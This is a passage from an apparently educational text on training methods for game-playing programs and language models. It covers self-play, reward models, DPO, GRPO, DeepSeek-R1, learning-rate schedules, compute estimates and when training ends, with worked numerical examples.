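Both Go studies suggest borrowing methods from games with hidden information, such as poker and Stratego, where a program has to be hard to exploit. Go players see the whole position, but players in these games have to be unpredictable, and simple self-play can keep cycling through the same strategies.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and a policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Against a copy of this policy, paper scores an average of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, while rock scores −0.1 and scissors −0.2, so training makes paper more likely. Once paper is common enough, scissors scores the most, and after that rock does. Playing each move a third of the time is the only strategy that no opponent can exploit, but the updates can keep cycling around it without settling on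 it.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, damp these cycles by adding a term to the loss that pulls the policy toward random play. They keep the update size proportional to the strength of this pull and reduce both during training. When they reduced the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

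Ataraxos, built with this method, plays Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. Training took 163 million games and one week on 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, and cost a few thousand dollars. A second network learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, which is possible because their true identities are available in self-play. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from this network, plays the game forward from each one, and makes one more policy update for the current decision only.

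The program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Earlier industry research on the game had cost millions of dollars without reaching the level of the best humans. The same techniques gave record results in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and in dou dizhu, a Chinese card game that sets one player against two. The result against Niemeijer is more convincing because he had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt. But 20 games against a person are a much weaker test than the one KataGo faced, against a program trained for thousands of GPU-days to find a flaw.

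Plain policy gradients can also produce strong players in hidden-information games. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a transformer to play an online strategy game using only wins and losses as the reward. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Training only on the moves with the highest advantages halved the compute needed for each round. Sokota's team used a related filter, keeping moves whose advantage was large in either direction. This made each round about 2.5 times faster and also produced a stronger player, for reasons the team could not explain.

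### Language models that set their own tasks

A language model has no board or fixed rules, so self-play requires another source of tasks and a way to check answers. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model acts as both a proposer, which writes tasks, and a solver, which tries to complete them. An environment checks that the tasks are valid and scores the solutions. The model learns from both roles without an outside collection of problems.

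The proposer's reward favors tasks that are hard but learnable, for the same reason that the baseline mattered above. If the solver always succeeds or always fails, every reward equals the average, so the advantage is zero. The solver can learn only from tasks that it sometimes solves, and these change as it improves. In Go, the difficulty adjusts automatically when the opponent is equally strong.

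Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, turned following instructions into a competitive game that a model with 3 billion weights played against itself. The model improved more on tests of following instructions than models trained on additional data. *Explorer-Zero* (October 2026) applied self-play to long tasks, with checkable rewards for separate parts of the work. This eases credit assignment, since a single score at the end of a long task, like the result of a long game, makes it hard to tell which steps helped.

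In such work, "zero data" usually refers only to the later training, because the starting model has already learned from human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) removes human text from the initial training too. Two models start from random weights. A generator writes short computer programs that output sequences of bytes, and a learner predicts each byte from the ones before it. The learner trains with ordinary cross-entropy, while reinforcement learning rewards the generator for sequences at the edge of what the learner can predict. Neither model trains on natural data, but the learner's loss on several natural datasets fell predictably as the researchers used more computation for self-play. They present the method as an initial proof of concept.

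## Scoring language models by preferences and checked answers

People want a chatbot's answers to be helpful, clear and tactful, but a request for advice has no single correct reply for a model to copy, and a conversation, unlike a game, has no rules that determine a winner. Imitating human writing would also reproduce its errors. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe, which a model should not repeat in half of its answers on the subject.

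Developers therefore use substitutes for a label or a final score. People can compare two answers and pick the better one. A program can check the answer if the task is something like arithmetic or code. Another language model can also grade the answer.

### Turning comparisons into a score

Picking the better of two answers is often easier than writing a good one. In *Lecture 8*, Nathan Lambert asks an audience to choose between short poems about an optimistic goldfish by two models. Most people could choose, though few could write a rule for what makes such a poem good. Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, traces reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to problems like this, which are hard to specify because people often can't put their preferences into words.

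A comparison is not yet a reward, and people cannot compare every answer a model produces during training. So developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would choose. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the scores of two answers, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a person prefers A:

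P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

This is softmax with two options, and the loss is the usual cross-entropy. The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the scores. The probability that a person prefers the higher-scored answer is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, and 88% for a gap of 2. If the reward model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2, but the person chooses A, the model gave that choice a probability of 27%, so the loss is 1.31. The slopes are −0.73 for A's score and +0.73 for B's, so the update raises A's score and lowers B's.

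The formula assumes that all answers to a prompt lie on one scale. It cannot represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If two groups of people want opposite things, the reward model learns a blend of their preferences.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI made the method famous with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

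1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch.
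3. The fine-tuned model answered another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning raised the reward model's score for its answers.

The third step needs a restraint, because the reward model has only seen answers like those of the starting model and its scores become unreliable for very different ones. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting:

reward = r − β ln(π/π_start),

where π and π_start are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to the answer. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 20 times as likely, the penalty is 0.3. The average of this logarithm is called the KL divergence, and the term is usually called a KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues note that it also keeps the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

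The best possible model under this reward multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to total 1. With β = 1, scoring one point higher than another answer multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so the starting probabilities matter much less.

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Scores on some public language tests fell, and the team reduced these drops by mixing in updates on pretraining text.

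The signal was noisy, as labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 70%. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the labelers and the researchers who instructed them, rather than to human values in general.

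### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. The formula for the best possible model also works in reverse: an answer's score must equal β ln(π/π_start) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, so the constant cancels, and the language model can learn directly from the pairs by minimizing

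loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(y₊)/π_start(y₊)) − β ln(π(y₋)/π_start(y₋))),

where y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ is the other one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The loss starts at 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the other's, it falls to 0.63. The gradient is largest for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round, and without this weighting the model could degenerate. In tests on models with up to 6 billion weights, direct preference optimization (DPO) did at least as well as the reinforcement learning it replaced. It is also much simpler to run, since the model generates nothing during training. But the pairs are fixed in advance, so nobody scores the new kinds of answers that the model starts to favor.

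### Checked answers

For some tasks, a program can judge the model's answers. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) gives the standard definition of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward is 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise.

Checking answers takes some preparation. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek had the model put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box so that a program could compare it with the reference answer. They left out proofs, which they could not easily verify. The original tests for programming contest problems were not public, so the researchers had an earlier model write programs to generate tests. They discarded the tests that correct solutions failed and, from the rest, kept those that caught faulty solutions.

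This kind of checker scores the final answer exactly but does not assess how the model reached it. DeepSeek's science questions had between four and eight options, so a model guessing at random would receive the full reward 12.5% to 25% of the time.

### Group relative policy optimization

As with games, the policy gradient needs a baseline, so that an answer counts as good only if it beats what the model would normally achieve. InstructGPT's algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets the baseline from a separate value model, which is usually about as large as the language model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. The language model attempts the same question several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline:

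advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The update then makes every token in the two right answers more likely and every token in the six wrong ones less likely. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) uses this version, in which the variance is an average over all the attempts. Dividing by seven instead of eight would give advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. Right answers get larger advantages when they are rarer, so if only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65 in the paper's version.

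If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, as for a self-play solver that always or never succeeds. *ExTra* (2026) gives a short proof that the gradient is then zero, apart from any drift penalty. This is common when questions are too easy or too hard for the model. If a model solves a question 25% of the time, about 10% of its groups will be useless because every attempt gets the same result, and this rises to 92% if it solves the question 1% of the time.

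GRPO also limits how far one set of attempts can move the model. The computer generates many attempts at once and spreads them over several updates, so the model has already changed by the time it reaches the later ones. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio ρ of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it, and maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where A is the advantage and clip holds the ratio inside the range. With ε = 0.2, once a token in a right answer is 20% more likely than before, raising it further earns nothing.

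DeepSeek argues against PPO partly because it takes more computation and partly because its value model has to predict from a partial response whether the final answer will be right. That is hard when the language model may still abandon a mistaken approach and start over. In DeepSeek's comparison on competition mathematics, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but nearly matched it after tuning, so GRPO's advantage there was mostly convenience.

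### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that a model called o1 got better at mathematics with more reinforcement learning, but it did not publish its training method. DeepSeek published its own in January 2025. In an experiment called R1-Zero, its researchers first applied GRPO to a pretrained model with 671 billion weights, without any supervised fine-tuning beforehand. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. The reward had one part for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning between the required markers.

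Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had given the model examples of checking its work at this stage. However, its pretraining data had included a great deal of worked mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

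R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. R1 therefore went through four training stages. The first was fine-tuning on thousands of readable solutions. The second was reinforcement learning on checked answers, with a bonus for staying in one language. The third was fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, including roughly 600,000 reasoning examples that the team had filtered for correct answers. The last stage combined checked answers with reward models for helpfulness and safety. The table gives scores in percent. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and in AlpacaEval 2.0 another model judges answers to open-ended requests.

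| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after the first fine-tuning | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 after the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after the second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, final | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Training with checked answers raised the mathematics score by 15 points and the AlpacaEval score by less than 6. The last stage raised the mathematics score by less than 2 points and the AlpacaEval score by more than 25. Some of that AlpacaEval gain may have come from the reward model, which was trained on a language model's judgments, giving high scores to the same kinds of answers as the language model that grades AlpacaEval. DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them risked exploiting the reward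 model's errors.

DeepSeek estimates that training R1-Zero and R1 and creating the fine-tuning data cost $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. This estimate excludes the cost of pretraining the starting model.

### What later reports changed

The method soon spread to much smaller models. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-billion-weight coding model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then RLVR on mathematics and executable code. Most open reports from 2026 describe methods that keep the group baseline but fix other details. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) traces several of these fixes to 2025 variants called DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO.

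A group of attempts is useless for training if every attempt got the same reward, so DAPO replaces such groups with new ones. This doesn't help with a question that the model never solves. For such questions, *LSPO* proposes a small set of extra weights that the model uses only while making its attempts.

With a limit of 1.2 on the ratio, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping stops it, but one with a probability of 0.01 can only reach 0.012. DAPO raises the upper limit and keeps the lower one unchanged, so the probabilities of rare tokens can rise further. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics problems, uses the same change.

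**Length.** The original formula averages over the tokens in each answer, so a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets half as much correction per token as one of 1,000. Dr. GRPO removes this bias toward long wrong answers. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that hardware failures can create the opposite bias. If the system restarts interrupted attempts from scratch, short answers are more likely to survive, and the model drifts toward writing them. The paper describes saving every token as the model produces it, so that an interrupted attempt can resume.

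*Aryabhata 2* subtracts the group mean from each answer's score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If one answer in eight is right, it gets +0.875 instead of +2.65. This removes the extra weight that division gives to groups with mostly right or mostly wrong answers. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a way of adapting the gradient to the local curvature of the loss, so the choice is still disputed.

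*Aryabhata 2* also dropped the drift penalty because the second copy of the model it requires would not fit in the memory of two H100 chips. It multiplies the scores for accuracy and format instead of adding them as DeepSeek did, so a well-formatted wrong answer scores zero. It ignores answers that hit the length limit because they are unfinished.

GSPO is for mixtures of experts, where ratios for single tokens can make training collapse. It uses one ratio for the whole answer.

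### Model graders and scoring guides

Most chatbot requests have no answer that a program could check. In InstructGPT's data, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts. For these, developers increasingly use a language model to grade the responses. A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving its verdict, rather than outputting only a number.

DeepSeek used such a grader to build R1's helpfulness reward. It gave DeepSeek-V3 a prompt and two answers, and told it to write its own answer before comparing them. Because graders can favor whichever answer comes first, DeepSeek repeated each comparison four times in random order, averaged the results, and kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. It then trained an ordinary reward model on the resulting 66,000 pairs, using preferences that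 came from a model rather than from people. For reasoning questions that simple rules could not grade, DeepSeek-V3 compared the answer with a reference.

A written scoring guide, or rubric, narrows the grader's task. For a question about storing cooked rice, a rubric might give one point each for advising prompt refrigeration, giving a time limit, mentioning reheating and staying under 100 words. If none of eight answers meets all four criteria, a pass/fail reward is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing from them. With points, an answer that meets three criteria gets a positive advantage over one that meets two. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) centers its experiment on this comparison and deliberately keeps the tied groups in its pass/fail control run.

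Scoring guides can also supplement an existing check. Tests can show whether a software agent fixed a bug, but not whether it worked sensibly along the way. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers used a grader with a scoring guide to help select attempts for fine-tuning such agents, and the agents did better on held-out tasks. The grader did not need to be an expert programmer, because it only had to verify specific points. But people still have to write most of the guides by hand, and nobody has a systematic way to find criteria that help.

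Writing out an assessment doesn't necessarily make a grader more accurate. In a comparison in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), a reward model with 8 billion weights that outputs only a number scored 69.3% on judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, while a generative one with 27 billion weights scored 69.0%. A grader can also pick the right answer for a bad reason. For *EnGRICH* (2026), researchers trained graders with help from human critiques and used a separate model to check whether each assessment covered between one and five decisive points. In a related approach, described in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), the grader writes its own guide and learns from a copy of itself that can see criteria written by experts.

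### How the signals compare

| Signal | Main cost | Noise | Coverage | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | People's time for every pair | High: InstructGPT's labelers agreed 73% of the time | Anything people can judge | One choice between whole answers |
| Reward model | Collecting the comparisons; cheap to run afterward | High, with consistent errors | Prompts and answers like those it trained on | One number per answer |
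| Automatic check | Building the checker and running it | Low, apart from lucky guesses and faulty tests | Tasks with a checkable result | Usually pass or fail |
| Model grader with a guide | Writing the guide and running a second large model | Varies with the grader and the guide | Most tasks that people can describe in writing | One score per criterion |

As with wrong labels, consistent errors do more damage than random ones. If a reward model always overrates long answers, the language model trained on its scores will learn to write longer ones.

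Generating an attempt can take longer than grading it, even though each attempt may yield only a single pass or fail. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces Microsoft AI's figures for a million attempts from one day of training. The median attempt took 7 minutes for mathematics and science, but 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering.

A single reward also doesn't show which part of the work was good. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) explains that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a decisive insight gets no more credit than a comma. A scoring guide contains more information, but most of it is lost when the grader adds the points into one reward.

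One remedy is to score the reasoning steps. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a version of GRPO in which each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for the steps that follow it. This requires a judge for unfinished reasoning, which is harder to build than a judge for final answers. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen team makes AI models think deeper with new algorithm* describes a method called FIPO that needs no extra judge. It gives more weight to tokens followed by larger changes in the model's later choices. On a 32-billion-weight model, it raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 50% with DAPO to 56%, while average reasoning length grew from about 4,000 tokens to more than 10,000. The team tested it only on mathematics.

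On-policy distillation gives the most detailed signal, because a teacher model scores every token of the student's answer. DeepSeek used it to combine more than ten specialist models into DeepSeek-V4. At each position, it compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, because comparing only the token the student chose gave noisy gradients and often made training unstable. The method requires teachers that are already trained, and DeepSeek had trained each specialist with fine-tuning and GRPO.

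## Repeating the update: schedules, compute and stopping

Instella-MoE, an open language model from the chip company AMD, took about 423,000 steps to pretrain. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture of experts with 16 billion weights, of which 2.8 billion are active for any one token. Each step used 4,096 passages of 4,096 tokens, or about 17 million tokens, and the whole run used 7.1 trillion. The learning rate rose to 0.0004 over the first 2,000 steps, stayed there for most of the run, and fell to 0.00004 in the final phase. The loss dropped sharply at first and then steadily, to about 1.7.

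The initial rise is the warm-up. While the weights are still random, the gradients are large, and Adam's running averages are based on only a few batches, so full-sized steps can make training unstable. Instella's warm-up took less than half a percent of the run.

### Cosine and warmup-stable-decay

For years, most language models followed a cosine schedule. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the usual formula for the learning rate at step t, once the warm-up is over:

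η = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(π(t − t_w)/(T − t_w))),

where t_w is the length of the warm-up and T is the total number of steps. Because T is in the formula, developers have to choose the length of the run before it starts. Leaving out the warm-up and letting the rate fall to zero, the rate at step 100,000 is 50% of its peak in a run of 200,000 steps, but 85% in a run of 400,000.

The warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD), which Instella used, holds the learning rate constant until the developers decide to finish. The table compares the two schedules, again without the warm-up.

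| Share of the run completed | Cosine rate, % of peak | WSD rate with a linear decay over the last 20%, % of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 |
| 75% | 15 | 100 |
| 90% | 2 | 50 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

With WSD, a team can save a checkpoint just before the decay, finish one version of the model, and later resume training from that checkpoint with more data. Zhou and colleagues note that large projects have adopted the schedule and that the stable phase often lasts weeks or months.

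Extending a cosine run means raising the learning rate again from near zero. According to *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026), this can cause loss spikes and make the model forget some of what it has learned. In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024), Wen, Li and colleagues doubt that the sudden increase causes this harm, because raising the rate after a short WSD decay did no comparable harm. They suspect that the cosine schedule itself leaves the model in a bad state for further training.

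They used this finding to simplify WSD. Their version decays the rate, saves the model, then raises the rate and continues from the decayed weights instead of returning to the weights from before the decay. They tested it on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights and budgets of 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens. Separate cosine runs for the three budgets would use 350 billion tokens in total. A single run of 200 billion tokens produced a model for each budget, with losses comparable to those of separately tuned cosine runs.

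### Why the loss drops during the decay

Under WSD, the loss stays higher than under a cosine schedule for most of the run, then falls quickly once the decay begins. The valley from the discussion of step size helps explain this. Suppose the curvature across the valley is 20, the floor slopes gently downward, and the noise in each batch adds a random error of typical size 1 to the slope across the valley. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weights keep bouncing between the sides, which adds an average of 0.025 to the loss. With a rate of 0.005, the bouncing adds only about 0.0013, and the weights settle to that level within about 20 steps. But the smaller rate makes progress along the floor ten times slower. It is therefore best to keep the rate high for as long as possible and lower it at the end.

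Wen's team calls this a river valley, with the river running along the floor. Their proofs assume that the loss has this shape, and they offer some evidence that it does. They measured the loss along straight lines between pairs of checkpoints. Between two checkpoints from the stable phase, the loss was lower in the middle than at either end, as it would be between opposite sides of a valley. Between two from the decay phase, it fell smoothly from the earlier checkpoint to the later one.

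They also suggest that the shape comes from differences in how predictable tokens are. Predictable tokens, such as those that complete a fact, would form the river, and tokens with many acceptable alternatives would form the hillsides. A toy model that predicts each token from only the one before it learned the predictable tokens during the stable phase and improved its predictions for uncertain ones during the decay phase. A large language model may not divide its learning between the two phases so clearly.

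### How long the decay should be

Wen's team found that the exact length of the decay made little difference as long as it took about 10% of the run and did not begin just after a loss spike. *IMU-1* (2026), a report on a small language model, gives different results. A decay over the last 20% of the run matched the cosine schedule's loss of 3.125, while 30% gave 3.172 and 10% gave 3.234. The model with no decay reached 3.188, oddly better than with a 10% decay, so the differences may partly be noise.

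Part of the disagreement may come from tuning. *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (2026) describes earlier work suggesting that the decay should last the whole run when the peak learning rate is well tuned. Studies that favored a shorter decay had not retuned the peak rate for each decay length.

The best schedule also depends on the optimizer. *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules* (2026) compared schedules on a model with 720 million weights, using tuned learning rates and three seeds. With ordinary Muon, WSD ended with a lower loss than cosine and a slightly lower one than a linear decay over the whole run. With a variant called MuonH, WSD had the highest loss of the three. Under ordinary Muon the weights grow during training, so an update of the same size turns them by a smaller angle, which has an effect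 similar to lowering the learning rate even during WSD's stable phase.

In some simple cases, the learning rate doesn't need to decay. *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules* (2026) considers noise that shrinks as the model's error does. Plain gradient descent then does best with a constant rate, because its steps shrink with the gradient. An optimizer that normalizes the gradient, as Adam does, keeps taking full-sized steps and can converge only if the rate falls.

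### How much computation a run takes

A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. As in the worked backpropagation example, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation, which adds 4 operations for a total of 6.

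With about 3 billion active weights and 7.1 trillion tokens, as for Instella, the estimate is

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (7.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ operations.

The more exact figure of 2.8 billion active weights gives 1.2 × 10²³ operations. A chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take nine and a half years to do them, and a thousand such chips would take three or four days.

The formula leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another in the attention blocks. For Instella's 27 layers and passages of 4,096 tokens, this adds roughly 8%. The addition grows with the length of the passage, so at 65,536 tokens, the longest Instella can handle, it would exceed the computation for the weights. Reinforcement learning also takes more computation per token than pretraining, because the model has to generate each attempt before training on it, which takes another 2N operations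 per token.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a rare indication of how much compute a leading developer uses. That limit is about 800 times the compute used to pretrain Instella. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited by backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The largest models may have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only most of them. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the models below the limit include some that set new performance records, and that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress.

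Pretraining no longer accounts for nearly all the computation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* says its share was 90% to 99% when the European Union drafted its AI Act, but that later stages are much more important now. These later stages can also improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

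### Why developers train past the compute-optimal point

For a fixed amount of computation, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. To find the best balance, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). They found that weights and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per weight. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training the earlier Gopher, which has 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, compared with 60% for Gopher.

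Substituting D = 20N into the estimate gives C ≈ 120N². For Instella's 1.2 × 10²³ operations, the rule gives about 32 billion weights and 630 billion tokens. Instella was trained on about 2,500 tokens per active weight, or about 440 per weight counting all 16 billion, rather than 20. Hoffmann's team derived the rule from models that use every weight for every token, so it does not apply exactly to a mixture of experts, but the difference is far too large for that to explain it.

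The rule minimizes the loss for a given amount of training compute and doesn't count the compute needed to use the model afterward. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token. If users send and receive 10 trillion tokens, a 32-billion-weight model needs 6.4 × 10²³ operations to serve them, more than five times the number used to train it. A model with 2.8 billion active weights needs less than a tenth as many. Developers who expect heavy use therefore accept less efficient training to get a model that takes less compute to run. Reinforcement learning strengthens this incentive because the model has to generate many attempts during training.

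### What ends a run

Training of small models often ends early because their performance on held-out data gets worse. Suppose the held-out loss at five checkpoints is 2.10, 1.95, 1.90, 1.93 and 1.99, while the training loss keeps falling. A rule that ends training after two checkpoints in a row without improvement would stop the run at the fifth checkpoint and keep the model from the third.

This rarely happens in pretraining, because most of the text in each batch is new to the model and the training loss is almost a held-out loss. The run usually ends when it has used its budget of chips, money or time, but it can also run out of suitable text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, but that the benefit of further passes eventually disappeared.

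Developers often stop reinforcement learning when the reward levels off. For one stage of Instella's training, Liu's team used a constant learning rate for 1,400 steps and tested how well the model followed instructions every 50 steps. A model may still be able to improve after a plateau. If it now solves all the tasks it can learn from and none of the others, GRPO's advantages are zero, and new tasks of the right difficulty may restart the improvement.

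Large runs seldom reach a minimum of the loss, and for some no minimum exists. When a network classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its raw scores lowers the cross-entropy further, so no finite weights minimize it. Instella's loss was still falling as training approached 7.1 trillion tokens. Developers therefore have to decide when a model is finished, and with WSD they do so when they start decaying the learning rate.

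### Double descent and grokking

Early stopping assumes that once held-out performance starts to get worse, it will not recover, but sometimes it does.

In classical statistics, a more flexible model does better on new data up to a point, then worse as it begins to fit the noise. Belkin and colleagues (2019) described a second improvement in models that are flexible enough to fit all the training data, and named the pattern double descent. Linear models show it exactly. Take n examples with p independent, normally distributed inputs, and add noise with a variance of 1 to the labels. On average, the noise adds p/(n − p − 1) to the squared error on new data if p is less than n − 1. If p is greater than n + 1 and training finds the smallest weights that fit, it adds n/(p − n − 1). With 100 examples, this gives:

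| Number of inputs | Added error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Near 100 inputs, essentially one choice of weights fits the data, and those weights must take extreme values to match the noise. With many more inputs, many choices fit, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the effect of the noise thinly across them. The total error also depends on how well the model captures the real pattern, so adding inputs does not always reduce it.

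In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern over the course of training. When they gave some training images random labels, the test error of large classifiers fell, rose and fell again. Stopping at the first rise would miss the second fall, though the second low point may not be lower than the first.

Grokking is a more extreme delay. In *Grokking*, Power and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all possible division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around as on a clock with 97 hours. The model got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do as well on the held-out half. Stopping at 10,000 steps would have suggested that it could only memorize.

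The improvement was more gradual than the scores suggest. Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how a similar network added numbers modulo 113. The network built up a general method based on sines and cosines while it still relied on memorized answers. Held-out accuracy jumped only when weight decay removed the memorized answers. These experiments repeat a small dataset thousands of times, so they are weak evidence that language models, which see most of their text once or a few times, improve in the same way.

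### Spikes, restarts and averaged checkpoints

Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) counted about 20 sudden rises in the loss while training PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. Each time, they restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches. The skipped batches caused no spike when the researchers trained on them from a different checkpoint, so the spikes came from a combination of particular data and particular weights.

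Gradient clipping is a common precaution against loss spikes. It shrinks any gradient whose overall length exceeds a limit, without changing its direction. With a limit of 1, for example, it shrinks a gradient of length 50 to a fiftieth of its size. Some large training runs have no spikes at all. Moonshot AI reported none while training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens.

Hardware failures are more frequent. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 lists 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, 419 of them unplanned. A training run can resume properly only if its checkpoint includes the optimizer's running averages and the position in the data and the schedule, as well as the weights.

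Developers can also combine checkpoints by averaging each weight across them. In the y = wx example with conflicting data, noisy steps moved w to 1.64 or 1.96, which average to the best value, 1.8. In the river valley, averaging points on opposite sides gives a point nearer the floor, so averaging has some of the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

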